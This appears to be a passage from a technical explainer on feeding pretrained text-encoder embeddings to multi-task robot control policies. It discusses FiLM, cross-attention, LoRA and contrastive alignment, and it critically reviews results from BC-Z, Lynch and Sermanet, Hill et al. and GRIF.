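# Pretrained text embeddings as task specifications for control policies

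## How an instruction becomes an input to a policy

A control policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. For a robot arm, the observation is usually a few camera images and the current joint positions, and the action is a small movement of the arm and gripper. The policy chooses a new action several times a second. Unlike a policy that has learned only one task, a policy that has learned many also needs an input that specifies which task to perform, because the same scene could call for opening a drawer or putting away a cup.

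One common way to supply that input is to pass a written instruction through a pretrained language model, called the text encoder, and give its output to the policy. This output, a single vector or a sequence of vectors, is called a text embedding. Written instructions are convenient for the person giving them, but the encoder learned which texts are similar from writing or, in some cases, captioned images, not from operating a robot. How much of the intended task the embedding conveys to the policy is therefore an empirical question.

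The policy is π(a | s, z), the probability of action a given observation s and task representation z. The notation follows *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), which splits a robot's controller into an encoder that turns a command into z and a control layer that turns s and z into an action. Such policies learn mostly from decision data, meaning recorded trajectories of states, actions and sometimes rewards. The control layer works the same way wherever z comes from, so z need not come from text.

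### Four choices of task representation

The simplest z is a one-hot code, a list of numbers with one position per task. With ten tasks, the code for the fourth has a 1 in fourth place and 0 elsewhere. Silva, Moorman and colleagues (2021), in *LANCON-LEARN*, raise two objections to it. The designer has to fix the length of the list in advance, so an eleventh task has no code. Every pair of codes is also equally far apart, so the codes don't reflect that opening a drawer is more closely related to opening a cupboard than to kicking a ball.

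A goal image is a picture of the scene as it should look afterwards. Its great advantage is that training data is easy to collect. As *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) points out, any recorded trial can serve as an example of reaching its own last frame, whereas language labels need a human annotator. The policy in *Octo* (2024) accepts either an instruction or a goal image, and on one test robot its success rate was 25% higher with images, probably because a picture holds more detail about how to reach the goal. But the user has to produce a picture of a state that does not exist yet, and even a good picture can leave the goal unclear. *Rearrangement* (2020) notes that an object out of view in the picture could be in many places, and that a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing to be inside another.

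A demonstration, such as a video of a person doing the task, also conveys the motion and its timing, but it leaves open which features of the performance matter. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a setting built around this problem, in which a robot has to put one of three objects into one of two containers. The demonstration left an ambiguity that only the instruction could resolve. However, the instruction named new objects in words that were new to the policy, and in those cases the demonstration showed more clearly what to grasp.

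Text is short and easy to edit, and Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging Language and Action* that it can express things that images and videos express badly, such as preferences, safety requirements and relations between objects. Text is vague about other details, so many different final states satisfy "Put the cup on the shelf." The main technical attraction of text over a one-hot code is that a pretrained encoder produces vectors that already have some similarity structure.

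### From words to vectors

A text encoder splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of transformer layers then repeatedly updates each vector using information from the others. The last layer outputs one vector per token, called its final hidden state, typically with several hundred entries. In "close the top drawer", the final hidden state for "close" can reflect that the thing to close is a drawer, unlike its starting vector.

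The designer can keep the encoder's whole sequence of hidden states or pool it into one vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared three ways of pooling the output of BERT, an early and widely used encoder: taking the hidden state of a special marker at the front of the sentence, averaging all the hidden states, or taking the largest value in each dimension. The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, instead uses the hidden state at the marker that ends the sentence (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). A single vector is easy to feed into a network but has to represent the verb, the object and the place together. With a sequence, the policy can learn which words to use.

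Pooling a strong language model's hidden states can produce sentence vectors that capture similarity in meaning rather poorly. Reimers and Gurevych tested whether the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way) ranks sentence pairs as human raters do. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BERT's front marker scored 29 and the average of its hidden states scored 55. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, scored 61. After they tuned BERT on sentence pairs labelled as entailing, contradicting or neutral, it scored 75. Pretrained text encoders therefore differ in how well their vectors capture sentence similarity. Even the score of 75 measures agreement with people's judgments of what sentences mean, not whether two tasks need the same arm movements.

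### How the embedding enters the network

The obvious method is concatenation, which appends z to the observation features and feeds the longer vector to the next layer. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) explain why this is limited. The layer's weights on z add an amount to each unit that does not depend on the image. At that layer, z can therefore shift a unit's output but cannot change how strongly the unit responds to the image. Later layers may or may not compensate. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, Silva and colleagues got training success of 0% with language, 8% with one-hot codes and 0% with random vectors when they concatenated z with the state. When they instead used z to re-weight the connections between modules of the network, the same three inputs reached 38%, 36% and 35%. Changing the kind of z made little difference in either design, so the main limitation was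 how z entered the network.

The method that Perez and colleagues propose, feature-wise linear modulation or FiLM, adds a scale to the shift:

FiLM(F_c) = γ_c · F_c + β_c

Here F_c is the c-th feature map inside an image network, and γ_c and β_c are numbers that a small learned function computes from z. Setting γ_c to 0 switches the feature off, and a negative γ_c flips its sign. For example, if one feature map responds to red things, "pick up the red block" could double it and "pick up the blue block" could switch it off. Concatenation is the special case in which γ_c is always 1.

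The way an instruction enters a policy can affect whether a robot follows it. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes adapting OpenVLA to a real two-armed robot. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained model that processes images and text together. The adapted policy received the instruction as ordinary text and also through FiLM, which used an averaged language embedding to scale and shift the policy's visual features. In two tasks, the instruction named one of three ingredients or objects. Without FiLM, the robot went for the right one 33% of the time, no better than chance. The instruction was still in the input, but the policy had learned to rely on incidental visual cues. The same model without FiLM did not have this problem in simulation, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

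Cross-attention uses the whole sequence of token vectors. Attention scores a query vector against each of a set of keys and returns an average of the corresponding values, weighted by those scores. *Robot-DIFT* (2026) uses the token vectors from a frozen CLIP text encoder as queries and the patches of the camera image as keys and values, so the vector for "drawer" can gather visual features from the part of the image where the drawer is. In other designs, the queries come from the network that produces actions, and the language features supply the keys and values.

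A closely related method gives the policy its instruction as prompt tokens. Octo places the token vectors from T5, another pretrained language model, before the image tokens in one sequence, and the transformer's attention combines them. Training randomly blanked out either the instruction or the goal image, so one network learned to accept both.

In *Freeze, Share, Shrink*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted recent robot policies by these routes and found that attention, in its various forms, was dominant. They also compared attention with modulation by training the part of a policy that generates actions on arm geometry alone (joint positions and the resulting hand positions), then freezing it and training only the parts that bring in images and instructions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, a FiLM-based policy scored 79.3% with normal training and 76.8% with this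 method, while a policy with cross-attention fell from 76.4% to 5.9%. The two policies differed in architecture, but a smaller ablation on a shared backbone found a difference in the same direction. It seems that FiLM allows everything specific to the task to be learned outside the action network, while attention spreads it through the network's own weights.

Many systems give the policy the instruction by more than one route. The small policy in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pooled vector to modulate both the selection of visual features and the action network, and also receives the individual token vectors as a prefix. When the team added a penalty on how much information the visual tokens could hold, success on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks with different goals, dropped from 95.8% to 33.0%. They attribute the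 drop to the penalty suppressing the instruction's influence on which visual features were selected.

Finally, z can determine the weights of the policy itself. A network that outputs the weights of another network is a hypernetwork. Perez and colleagues count FiLM as a modest example, since it generates two numbers per feature map. CLIP's text encoder also fits this definition, because the vectors it produces for a list of class names act as the weights of a linear image classifier. The TeNet system generates a complete policy from the instruction.

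### Frozen encoders, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights, so designers can compute each instruction's embedding once and store it. Training on robot data also cannot damage the encoder's representations of other sentences. Zhou and colleagues use a frozen DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The task representation can still change during training, because nearly every system puts a small trainable layer between the encoder and the policy, and that layer can stretch some directions of the embedding space and flatten others.

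Full fine-tuning backpropagates the error in the predicted actions through the policy into the encoder and updates all of the encoder's weights. Chen and colleagues do this with a very small T5, which they chose because their instructions are short and come from a closed set. Fine-tuning can correct embeddings that don't suit the task. Silva and colleagues, who trained their language model along with the policy, observed that the embeddings of the commands for opening a door and opening a drawer started out close together, as the wording would suggest, but moved apart during training because the two skills differ. The risk is that a robot dataset may have millions of frames but only ten distinct sentences, and nothing in the training objective constrains how the model handles any others.

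Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between these. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a correction to it, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 768 by 768 matrix and r = 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model, and afterwards one can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA with very large models in mind. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. A typical robot policy's text encoder is about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, so memory is a weaker reason to use LoRA there. A better reason may be that LoRA limits how far a handful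 of sentences can reshape the encoder, although a low-rank change can still be large.

### Why an encoder trained without robots could help, and when it cannot

The case for using a pretrained text encoder starts from the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina et al., 2019) illustrates it with "scorpion" and "spider". Both words appear near "venomous", so a model trained on text gives them similar vectors, and a system that has learned something about spiders can apply it to scorpions. The survey suggests that knowledge about goals, and about what objects are good for, might transfer to agents in the same way.

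For a policy, the argument also requires actions to vary smoothly with z, meaning that moving z by a distance δ changes the action by at most Kδ, for some constant K. For example, suppose an action is +1 for pulling a drawer and −1 for pushing it. If "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer open" lie 0.1 apart and K is 2, the two actions differ by at most 0.2, so a policy trained only on the first sentence will still pull when given the second. The same reasoning applies to a new task whose embedding lies between or near those of familiar tasks. It extends further if the embeddings preserve analogies. Luketina and colleagues describe an earlier agent whose designers forced the difference between the embeddings of "visit X" and "visit Y" to match the difference between those of "pick up X" and "pick up Y". The agent could then follow combinations it had not trained on.

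The bound becomes a problem when instructions with nearby embeddings require opposite actions. Suppose "close the drawer" also lies 0.1 from "open the drawer". The actions must differ by 2, so K has to be at least 20 in that neighbourhood, which is steep enough that a paraphrase 0.1 away may also flip the action. A trained layer can prevent this if changes of wording and changes of task move the vector in different directions, because it can ignore the first and amplify the second. If both move the vector in the same direction, no amount of training on the canonical instruction, the wording used in the data, will teach the layer to distinguish them.

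If two opposite tasks have the same embedding, a policy cannot do both reliably when the scenes look alike. A policy trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of pulls and pushes will output their average, which is 0, and the arm will not move. A policy that samples its actions will pull or push at random. Text embeddings may cause this kind of problem because "open" and "close" appear in similar contexts, as "scorpion" and "spider" do.

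### The contrastive loss

One remedy is to train the encoder so that its vectors reflect behaviour. Contrastive alignment does this by raising the similarity of matching pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. The usual form comes from CLIP, which applied it to images and captions. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to instructions and trajectories.

Take a batch of N instructions, each with a trajectory that carries it out. One encoder turns instruction i into a vector uᵢ, another turns trajectory j into a vector vⱼ, and their scaled similarity is Sᵢⱼ = α · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ), where α is a positive number that the model also learns. The loss is

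L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first term measures how well instruction i is matched to its own trajectory among the N trajectories, and the second measures how well trajectory i is matched to its own instruction among the N instructions. Here is an invented batch of three.

| Instruction | Arm opens drawer | Arm lifts red block | Arm lifts blue block | Probability of the correct pair |
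|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the drawer" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| "pick up the red block" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "pick up the blue block" | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.07, 0.41 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.27. This table is symmetric, so the columns give the same mean and the whole loss is about 0.27. Assigning equal probability to all three options would give a loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

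Most of the remaining loss comes from the two block-lifting tasks. In the second row, the wrong block has a probability of 0.24 and the drawer only 0.09. Training pushes each mismatched pair apart in proportion to its probability, so it pushes hardest on the most plausible mismatches. This is useful for separating "open" from "close", provided that both appear in the same batch.

The loss treats every mismatch as equally wrong, so it does not reward placing the red lift nearer to the blue lift than to the drawer. Any such arrangement has to come from the encoders or the trajectories. If a batch contains two paraphrases of one task, the loss counts each as a mismatch for the other's trajectory and pushes them apart. Part of an improvement in the loss can also come from α alone. Doubling α would raise the second row's probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing any vector. CLIP caps this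 scale at 100 to keep training stable.

### Four properties

People often say that an embedding carries the meaning of a task. This can refer to at least four properties, and a system may have some without the others.

Separation means that different tasks have representations a policy can distinguish. For example, "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" should not map to nearly the same point. One-hot codes and random vectors have perfect separation by construction.

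Wording invariance means that paraphrases of one task lead to the same behaviour. A policy trained on "open the drawer" should do the same thing when given "pull the drawer out". An encoder that returned the same vector for every sentence would be perfectly invariant, but it would not separate different tasks. An encoder that assigned each distinct sentence its own random vector would separate tasks well, but the vectors for paraphrases would be unrelated.

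Task geometry means that distances between embeddings match how similar the tasks are in behaviour. For example, the embeddings of commands to turn a dial to 10 and 20 degrees should be close together, and the embedding of a command to turn it to 170 degrees should be far from both. One-hot codes separate the commands but lack this geometry, because they are all equally far apart. Embeddings can also have the right geometry without enough separation. If all the distances shrink by a factor of a thousand, their proportions stay the same, but a reasonably smooth policy will no longer distinguish the commands. Even flawless embeddings of the canonical instructions do not determine where a paraphrase such as "crank it nearly all the way round" will be embedded.

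Behavioural control means that changing the instruction, with the scene fixed, changes the behaviour to match. With a red and a blue block on the table, swapping one word should send the arm to the other block. A policy can have this control using one-hot codes, without any embedding geometry, or have it only for canonical instructions and fail when they are reworded. A policy can also lack control even when the embedding is good, because it may have learned not to use z. This is roughly what happened to the two-armed robot that chose at random once its FiLM layers were removed.

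A policy's success rate alone is poor evidence that the instruction controls its behavior. Chen and colleagues trained their policy with and without the instruction on two benchmarks. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't show which task to do, removing the instruction cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%, close to the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks where the scene does show which task to do, the policy trained without the instruction completed about three quarters of trials, slightly more than the one trained with it.

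## BC-Z and the agents before it: sentence vectors in place of task labels

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams at Google and DeepMind replaced the task labels used in earlier multi-task policies with the output of a frozen text encoder. The first team wanted an agent trained on computer-generated commands to handle commands from people. The second wanted to label as little robot data as possible, and the third wanted a robot to do tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it. Their tests reflect these different goals, so a good score on one is sometimes poor evidence of the ability another measured.

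### From template commands to people's own

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which can take millions of attempts. People can't type that many instructions, so simulators usually generate them from templates, and agents trained on them adapt badly to other wording. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* by passing the template commands through BERT.

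Their agent moved around a simulated room in first-person view and chose among 26 actions. In one task, the command was "Find a" plus one of 80 object names, and the agent had to lift the named object from a pair. In the other, commands had the form "Put a mug on the tray", and the room held three movable objects plus a bed and a tray, so a random placement was right one time in six. Training took about 7 million episodes for finding and 30 million for putting. The team kept BERT frozen because they expected so many updates on so few sentences to overfit it to the templates.

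They then changed the wording, with no further training. One test swapped in synonyms supplied by native speakers, such as "locomotive" for "train". Another used commands that people had typed after looking around the simulated room, complete with typos and misidentified objects. The putting templates contained 19 different words, and the typed commands contained 180. These are the success rates for putting, in per cent:

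| Encoder | Template | New word for object | New word for surface | Both new | People's commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random placement) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Fixed random vectors, averaged | 99 | 59 | 22 | 15 | 39 |
| Transformer without pretraining, typo training | 97 | 36 | 36 | 13 | 56 |
| BERT's starting vectors only, plus a trained layer | 99 | 57 | 47 | 36 | 55 |
| BERT, averaged | 99 | 94 | 74 | 57 | 49 |
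| BERT plus trained attention, typo training | 98 | 88 | 79 | 70 | 70 |
| Human players | – | – | – | – | 69 |

"Typo training" means the team gave each character in the training commands a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. The trained attention in the sixth row combines BERT's token vectors with visual features.

On the templates, fixed random vectors did as well as BERT, because the agent only had to tell the training commands apart. When the surface had a new name, the agent succeeded 74% of the time with BERT, 22% with random vectors, and 9% with a transformer that treated each whole word as a unit and had no pretraining. An agent that recognised the object and guessed between bed and tray would be right half the time, so in the two weaker cases the unfamiliar word seems to have disrupted the whole behaviour and not just the choice of surface.

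BERT's use of context also mattered. With both nouns replaced, an agent using only BERT's context-free starting vectors scored 36%. This agent isn't quite comparable to the one using averaged BERT, because it had a trained attention layer that could have overfitted to the templates. But an agent using full BERT with a similar trained layer on top still scored 56%.

The case for pretraining is weaker on people's own commands, where averaged BERT scored 49%, below the 56% of a transformer that had no pretraining but was trained on typos. Much of the difference between template commands and people's commands was apparently spelling. Combining pretraining with typo training raised the score to 70%. On the finding task, where chance is 50%, the best BERT agent scored 76% on people's wording and the best agent without pretraining scored 70%. Hill and colleagues argue that their best agents were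 close to the ceiling, since human players following the same commands scored 75% on finding and 69% on putting. The human scores are rough because they come from five testers and twenty episodes.

The synonym lists are also rough. For the finding task, they include "flute" for a vase and "flower" for a switch. They also list "pen" and "pencil" as synonyms for each other, although each word was already the training name of a separate object. These choices add some noise to the 77% that averaged BERT scored on this task.

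The experiment is a good test of wording invariance for nouns but a weak one for the rest of the sentence. Each task had a single verb and the surfaces never moved, so the verb and word order gave the agent no information beyond what the nouns provided. Hill and colleagues left verbs to future work. The putting task also shows behavioural control, because the agent could be asked for any of six placements in the same room. The experiment offers only a hint about task geometry. When the team added a trained attention layer to BERT, training on the templates spread apart both the object nouns and their synonyms, even though the agent had never encountered the synonyms.

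### One policy for goal images and sentences

Imitation learning avoids the millions of trials but needs demonstrations, and a language policy also needs someone to describe them. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) aimed to reduce the work of both. They started from about seven hours of "play", in which people operated a simulated robot arm at a desk with no assigned task, opening the drawer, sliding the door, pressing buttons and moving a block. They cut the recording into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds and used each window's last frame as its goal image. For 10,000 of the windows, about 0.1% of the data, annotators watched the clip and wrote the instruction they would give to get from the first frame to the last.

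A single policy learns from both kinds of label. One encoder, g, turns a goal image into a vector of 32 numbers, and another, h, turns a sentence into a vector in the same space. Leaving out an extra variable that represents the different ways of reaching a goal, the loss is

L = ½ · E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g(image)) ] + ½ · E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, h(sentence)) ]

The first average runs over windows with goal images and the second over windows with sentences. Each term is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions the person took. The two encoders have to produce compatible vectors only because the same policy must turn either encoder's output into the right movements; the loss doesn't compare g(image) with h(sentence), as contrastive alignment would. Because the policy is shared, it can learn how to pull a drawer from the millions of windows with images, and the 10,000 sentences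 are needed mainly to teach h which vectors lead to drawer-pulling.

The team tested 18 tasks, again with human-written instructions. A policy given sentences succeeded 68.6% of the time and one given goal images 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A more conventional policy, trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, each paired with a sentence, reached 20.0%. Part of that gap came from its smaller amount of training data, but a policy trained on an equally small sample of play still reached 47.1%.

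Lynch and Sermanet also fixed a flaw in earlier tests by starting every trial from the same neutral pose. Those tests had started trials in the first state of a recorded demonstration, so the arm might already be hovering by the drawer when the instruction was to open it. With one room, one starting pose and 18 possible tasks, the policy had to get the task from the instruction, so its success rate is better evidence than usual that the instruction controlled its behaviour. When they gave the policy four instructions in a row, each as soon as it had finished the last, it completed 52.1% of the steps.

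The language encoder h had so far learned language only from the 10,000 sentences. The team then replaced its first stage with a frozen Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into 512 numbers, and trained a small network to map those numbers to the shared space. The success rate rose from 68.6% to 74.1% on single tasks and from 52.1% to 61.8% on chains of four tasks. About three quarters of these test instructions also appeared word for word in training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the encoder handles new wording.

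The team produced 14,609 instructions by replacing one or more words in each test instruction with synonyms absent from training. For example, "drag the block from the shelf" became "retrieve the brick from the cupboard". They also translated the original and reworded instructions into 16 languages.

| Sentence encoder | Original wording | Synonyms | 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the robot data | 68.6% | 37.6% | 27.9% |
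| Pretrained and frozen | 74.1% | 60.2% | 56.0% |

The policy that scored 27.9% used an encoder that had learned only English, so the foreign instructions should have been close to meaningless to it. Lynch and Sermanet explain that the policy fell back on the most common movements in the play data, which sometimes happened to complete the task. They also report 0% for a policy that acts at random, but a better baseline is a policy that plays sensibly without understanding the instructions, which seems to score about 28%. With English synonym instructions, the policy without pretraining scored only about 10 points above that baseline, while the pretrained one scored about 32 points above it.

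This is a broader test of wording invariance than the synonyms in the simulated room, because verbs change as well as nouns. The nouns were easier, however, because the desk had only one movable block and "brick" could hardly refer to anything else. The pretrained encoder's success still fell by 14 points when the wording changed. Lynch and Sermanet stress that none of this tests new tasks; the encoder gave people more ways to ask for behaviour that the policy had already learned.

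This robustness may not require a whole-sentence encoder. In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used frozen GloVe vectors for single words and trained a small recurrent network to combine them. Their simulated arm had to pick up a cup and pour its contents into the right bowl. It completed the whole sequence in 84% of trials with generated instructions and 64% with 160 sentences from four new users. Most of the drop was in pouring, which fell from 85% to 69%, while picking fell from 98% to 93%. They did not compare encoders, so it is hard to say what BERT would have added. But their training set drew on 45,000 different generated sentences, built from 200 human descriptions, and that variety may have provided some of the robustness that comes from pretraining elsewhere.

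Google kept collecting many free-form instructions. Google Research's *Talking to Robots in Real Time* describes a later policy with an estimated average success rate of 93.5% over 87,000 short instructions, such as nudging a yellow heart-shaped block a bit to the right.

### BC-Z and tasks without demonstrations

BC-Z applied the idea to real robots and to new tasks. A new task has no one-hot code, but a sentence encoder still produces a vector for its command. Jang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the policy would respond sensibly to that vector.

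BC-Z used 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots, about 125 hours in all. In more than half of these, a partly trained policy attempted the task, and a human operator took over when the policy was about to make a mistake. Each task had one command, such as "place the bottle in the ceramic bowl". The encoder q(z|w) was again the frozen Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, and FiLM layers fed its 512-number output into the policy's image network. The control layer π output a movement ten times a second.

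During training, the team added random noise to the task embedding z. They describe this in an appendix as critical to getting the policy to use the embedding at all. Without the noise, the policy relied on incidental features of the camera image. They do not explain why noise in an input should make a network use it more.

The sentence vectors have length 1. If the reported 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the 512 entries, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3, which is more than twice the length of the vector itself. But the noise is spread over 512 directions, so it moves z by only about 0.1 along the line between any two given commands. Two commands that lie 1 apart remain easy to distinguish, but two that lie 0.1 apart blur together. The noise therefore pushes the policy to act the same way throughout a neighbourhood of each training command,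 which it needs to do to handle new sentences.

The training tasks fell into two families with separate sets of objects, 21 tasks in one and 79 in the other. Four of the held-out tasks used only objects from the larger family. The rest mixed the two, as in "place grapes in ceramic bowl", where the grapes and the bowl had never appeared in the same training scene. The text of the paper counts 29 held-out tasks, but the results cover 28. Averaging the per-task results for each group gives the following, with four or five distracting objects on the table for the new tasks:

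| Task input | 21 training tasks | 4 new tasks, one object family | 24 new tasks, mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 42% | not possible | not possible |
| Sentence | 40% | 48% | 29% |
| Videos of people | 24% | 19% | 2% |

The training tasks in the first column include some hard ones, such as standing a bottle upright, so comparing the columns does not fairly measure how much harder new tasks are.

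The abstract reports a 44% success rate on 24 unseen tasks, an average that leaves out the tasks on which the robot never succeeded. Over all 28 tasks, the policy with sentence input averaged 38% with one distracting object and 32% with four or five. These results are still impressive compared with those of the dedicated policies that Jang and colleagues trained for the four easier tasks, which never succeeded despite more than 300 demonstrations each. The multi-task policy succeeded at "place sponge in tray" 82% of the time without any demonstrations of that task.

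On the training tasks, the robot did about as well with sentences as with one-hot codes, so on average the sentence vectors were separated enough for the policy to tell the tasks apart. Results on some individual tasks differed widely, however. The robot moved its arm in a circle in 69% of trials with a one-hot code but 12% with a sentence, and dragged a bowl in a circle in 32% with a code but 0% with a sentence. It placed a pepper on a sponge more often with the sentence, in 83% of trials compared with 36%. Jang and colleagues do not discuss these cases. Poor separation does not obviously explain the arm-circling result, since "move the arm in a circular motion" is worded quite unlike the other commands.

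The team concludes that the control layer limited performance on the held-out tasks too, more than the embedding did. That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the training tasks. Training a one-hot policy directly on the held-out tasks would have been a fairer check, because it would have shown how often the robot could succeed with a perfect task label. In support of their view, they note that the robot usually moved towards the correct objects and then failed in the last centimetre, for example by not closing the gripper. They do not report how often it chose the correct objects, which would have measured behavioural control more directly than success did. The experiment did not test wording invariance, since every task had only one command.

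### Pulling videos towards sentences

BC-Z could also take its task from videos of people. The team recorded 18,726 of them and trained an image network to turn 20 frames into a vector of 512 numbers with length 1. For a video and a robot demonstration of the same task, the loss was

L = −log π(a | s, z_video) + (1 − z_video · z_sentence)

The first term rewards video vectors from which the policy can predict the right actions. The second is the cosine distance between the video's vector and the vector of the task's command. The sentence encoder is frozen, so training can reduce this distance only by changing the video's vector.

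Unlike a contrastive loss, this regression loss has no mismatched pairs to push apart. The separation between videos comes from the distances the sentence encoder already put between their commands, so the loss pulls videos close together when their commands are close together.

The team had first tried a contrastive loss between videos, with no language. The vectors collapsed into two clusters, one for each family of objects. The network had apparently learned to recognise which objects were on the table. That is easier than recognising what the person did with them, and it works nearly as well for telling most pairs of videos apart. Sentence vectors gave the network a target that depended on the task. In a version trained on the regression loss alone, the vector for a new video of a training task was closest to that of the correct command, out of 100, 84% of the time.

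That accuracy did not carry over to new tasks. With videos as input, success was 19% on the four tasks from one object family and 2% on the mixed ones. One likely reason is that the video network had only 100 distinct target embeddings to learn from, so it could memorize them without learning where to place a new task. The sentence encoder had already learned from a huge amount of text how to embed unfamiliar sentences.

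*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* raises the separate objection that the regression loss turns the demonstration's vector into a copy of the sentence's vector, discarding whatever only the demonstration shows. On the paper's simulated benchmark, a re-implementation of BC-Z with demonstrations as input succeeded 6.7% of the time. The same network reached 20.8% when a contrastive loss tied demonstrations to sentences. BC-Z has remained a common baseline, including for Text-to-Decision Agent.

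### How far familiar words go

Every verb and object name in BC-Z's 28 held-out commands also occurs in its training commands. For example, "push tray across the table" was new, but the robot had practised pushing a bowl and an eraser, and had put many things in the tray. A code with one slot for the verb, one for the object and one for the destination or tool could therefore specify all 28 tasks without any knowledge from pretraining. Word order is nearly redundant, since the words "wipe", "tray" and "sponge" have only one sensible arrangement. Jang and colleagues did not try such a code, so their results do not show that pretraining on text was necessary.

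The results show that the policy could use the parts of a frozen sentence vector in new combinations, which a one-hot code does not allow. This is some evidence of useful task geometry, in which "pick up X" differs from "push X" in a similar way for every X. The control layer also had to carry out movements on objects it had never practised them on, and it did so with uneven success. "Wipe tray with sponge" was very close to the training data, which included wiping the tray with a towel, a brush and an eraser, and wiping two bowls with a sponge. On this task, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials with one distracting object and in none with four or five.

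*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* reports a harder test, in which the commands contain new words. A simulated robot was trained on 198 commands of the form "put [object] in [container]", each represented by the average of its token vectors from MiniLM, a frozen encoder. The 102 test commands referred to the object by a name, colour or shape that was absent from training. With only the sentence as input, the robot succeeded 17.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% with a one-hot code.

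The 17.1% success rate is no evidence that the policy understood the new object words. All the container words were familiar, so a policy that understood them and guessed among the three objects would choose correctly a third of the time. A policy trained directly on the test tasks, with one-hot codes, succeeded in 69.3% of trials, so guessing the object with that level of skill would succeed in about 23%. That estimate is probably too high, because the robot was probably less skilled with unfamiliar objects. In an easier version, where the robot had trained with all the objects and only the colour and shape words were new, it succeeded in 25.4% of trials, compared with about 21% for guessing by the same calculation.

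Agents did follow commands with new words in the two experiments from 2020, but those words were synonyms for words in the training commands, and the agents had already learned the task. The encoder only had to place "locomotive" near "train". A new colour word may also be near some training words, but those are other colours, and following the nearest one would send the arm to the wrong object. Later experiments have used newer text encoders in the same role, but a policy cannot learn from a better encoder alone how an unfamiliar colour appears in its camera images.

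## GRIF: aligning an instruction with the change it asks for

Most robot data has no sentence attached. Lynch and Sermanet relied on a shared policy to connect their few sentences with goal images. GRIF, the method in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, also compares sentences and goal images directly. The team had about 54,000 trajectories of a real robot arm moving utensils, toy food and towels around 24 small kitchen and tabletop scenes. Only 7,000 had an instruction, but all could provide goal images. GRIF uses all 54,000 to learn how to move, and the 7,000 to learn which instruction goes with which task.

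### Why the start image matters

GRIF has one encoder for instructions, f(ℓ), and another for goals, h(s₀, g), which takes one image of the scene at the start and one at the end. Either encoder can supply the task representation z to the same policy.

The instruction "move the metal pan to the left" shows why the goal encoder needs both the start and final images. A pan that ends up in the middle of the table could have moved left from the right side or right from the left side, and the final image would be the same. An encoder that receives only the final image must give both trajectories the same vector, which contrastive training then pulls towards two opposite instructions. If the encoder also receives the start image, it can give the two trajectories different vectors.

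The start image also shows which object moved. A final image alone, with a knife on a cloth and a pepper in a pan, fits "put the knife on the cloth" and "put the pepper in the pan" equally well.

GRIF applies the contrastive loss described earlier to f(ℓ) and h(s₀, g). The choice of mismatched pairs matters because most examples in a random batch come from different scenes, so the encoders could match instructions to images just by recognising the objects, as BC-Z's video network apparently did. The GRIF team therefore drew half of each batch of 256 at random and the other half in the order in which the trajectories were stored, which put many examples from the same scene in one batch. The encoders have to represent what happened in the scene to distinguish these examples.

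### Making CLIP take two images

Seven thousand labels are not many, so both encoders start from CLIP. CLIP's image encoder accepts only one image, however. The team copied the weights W of its first layer, halved both copies and placed them side by side. With two images as input, the layer computes

½(W s₀ + W g)

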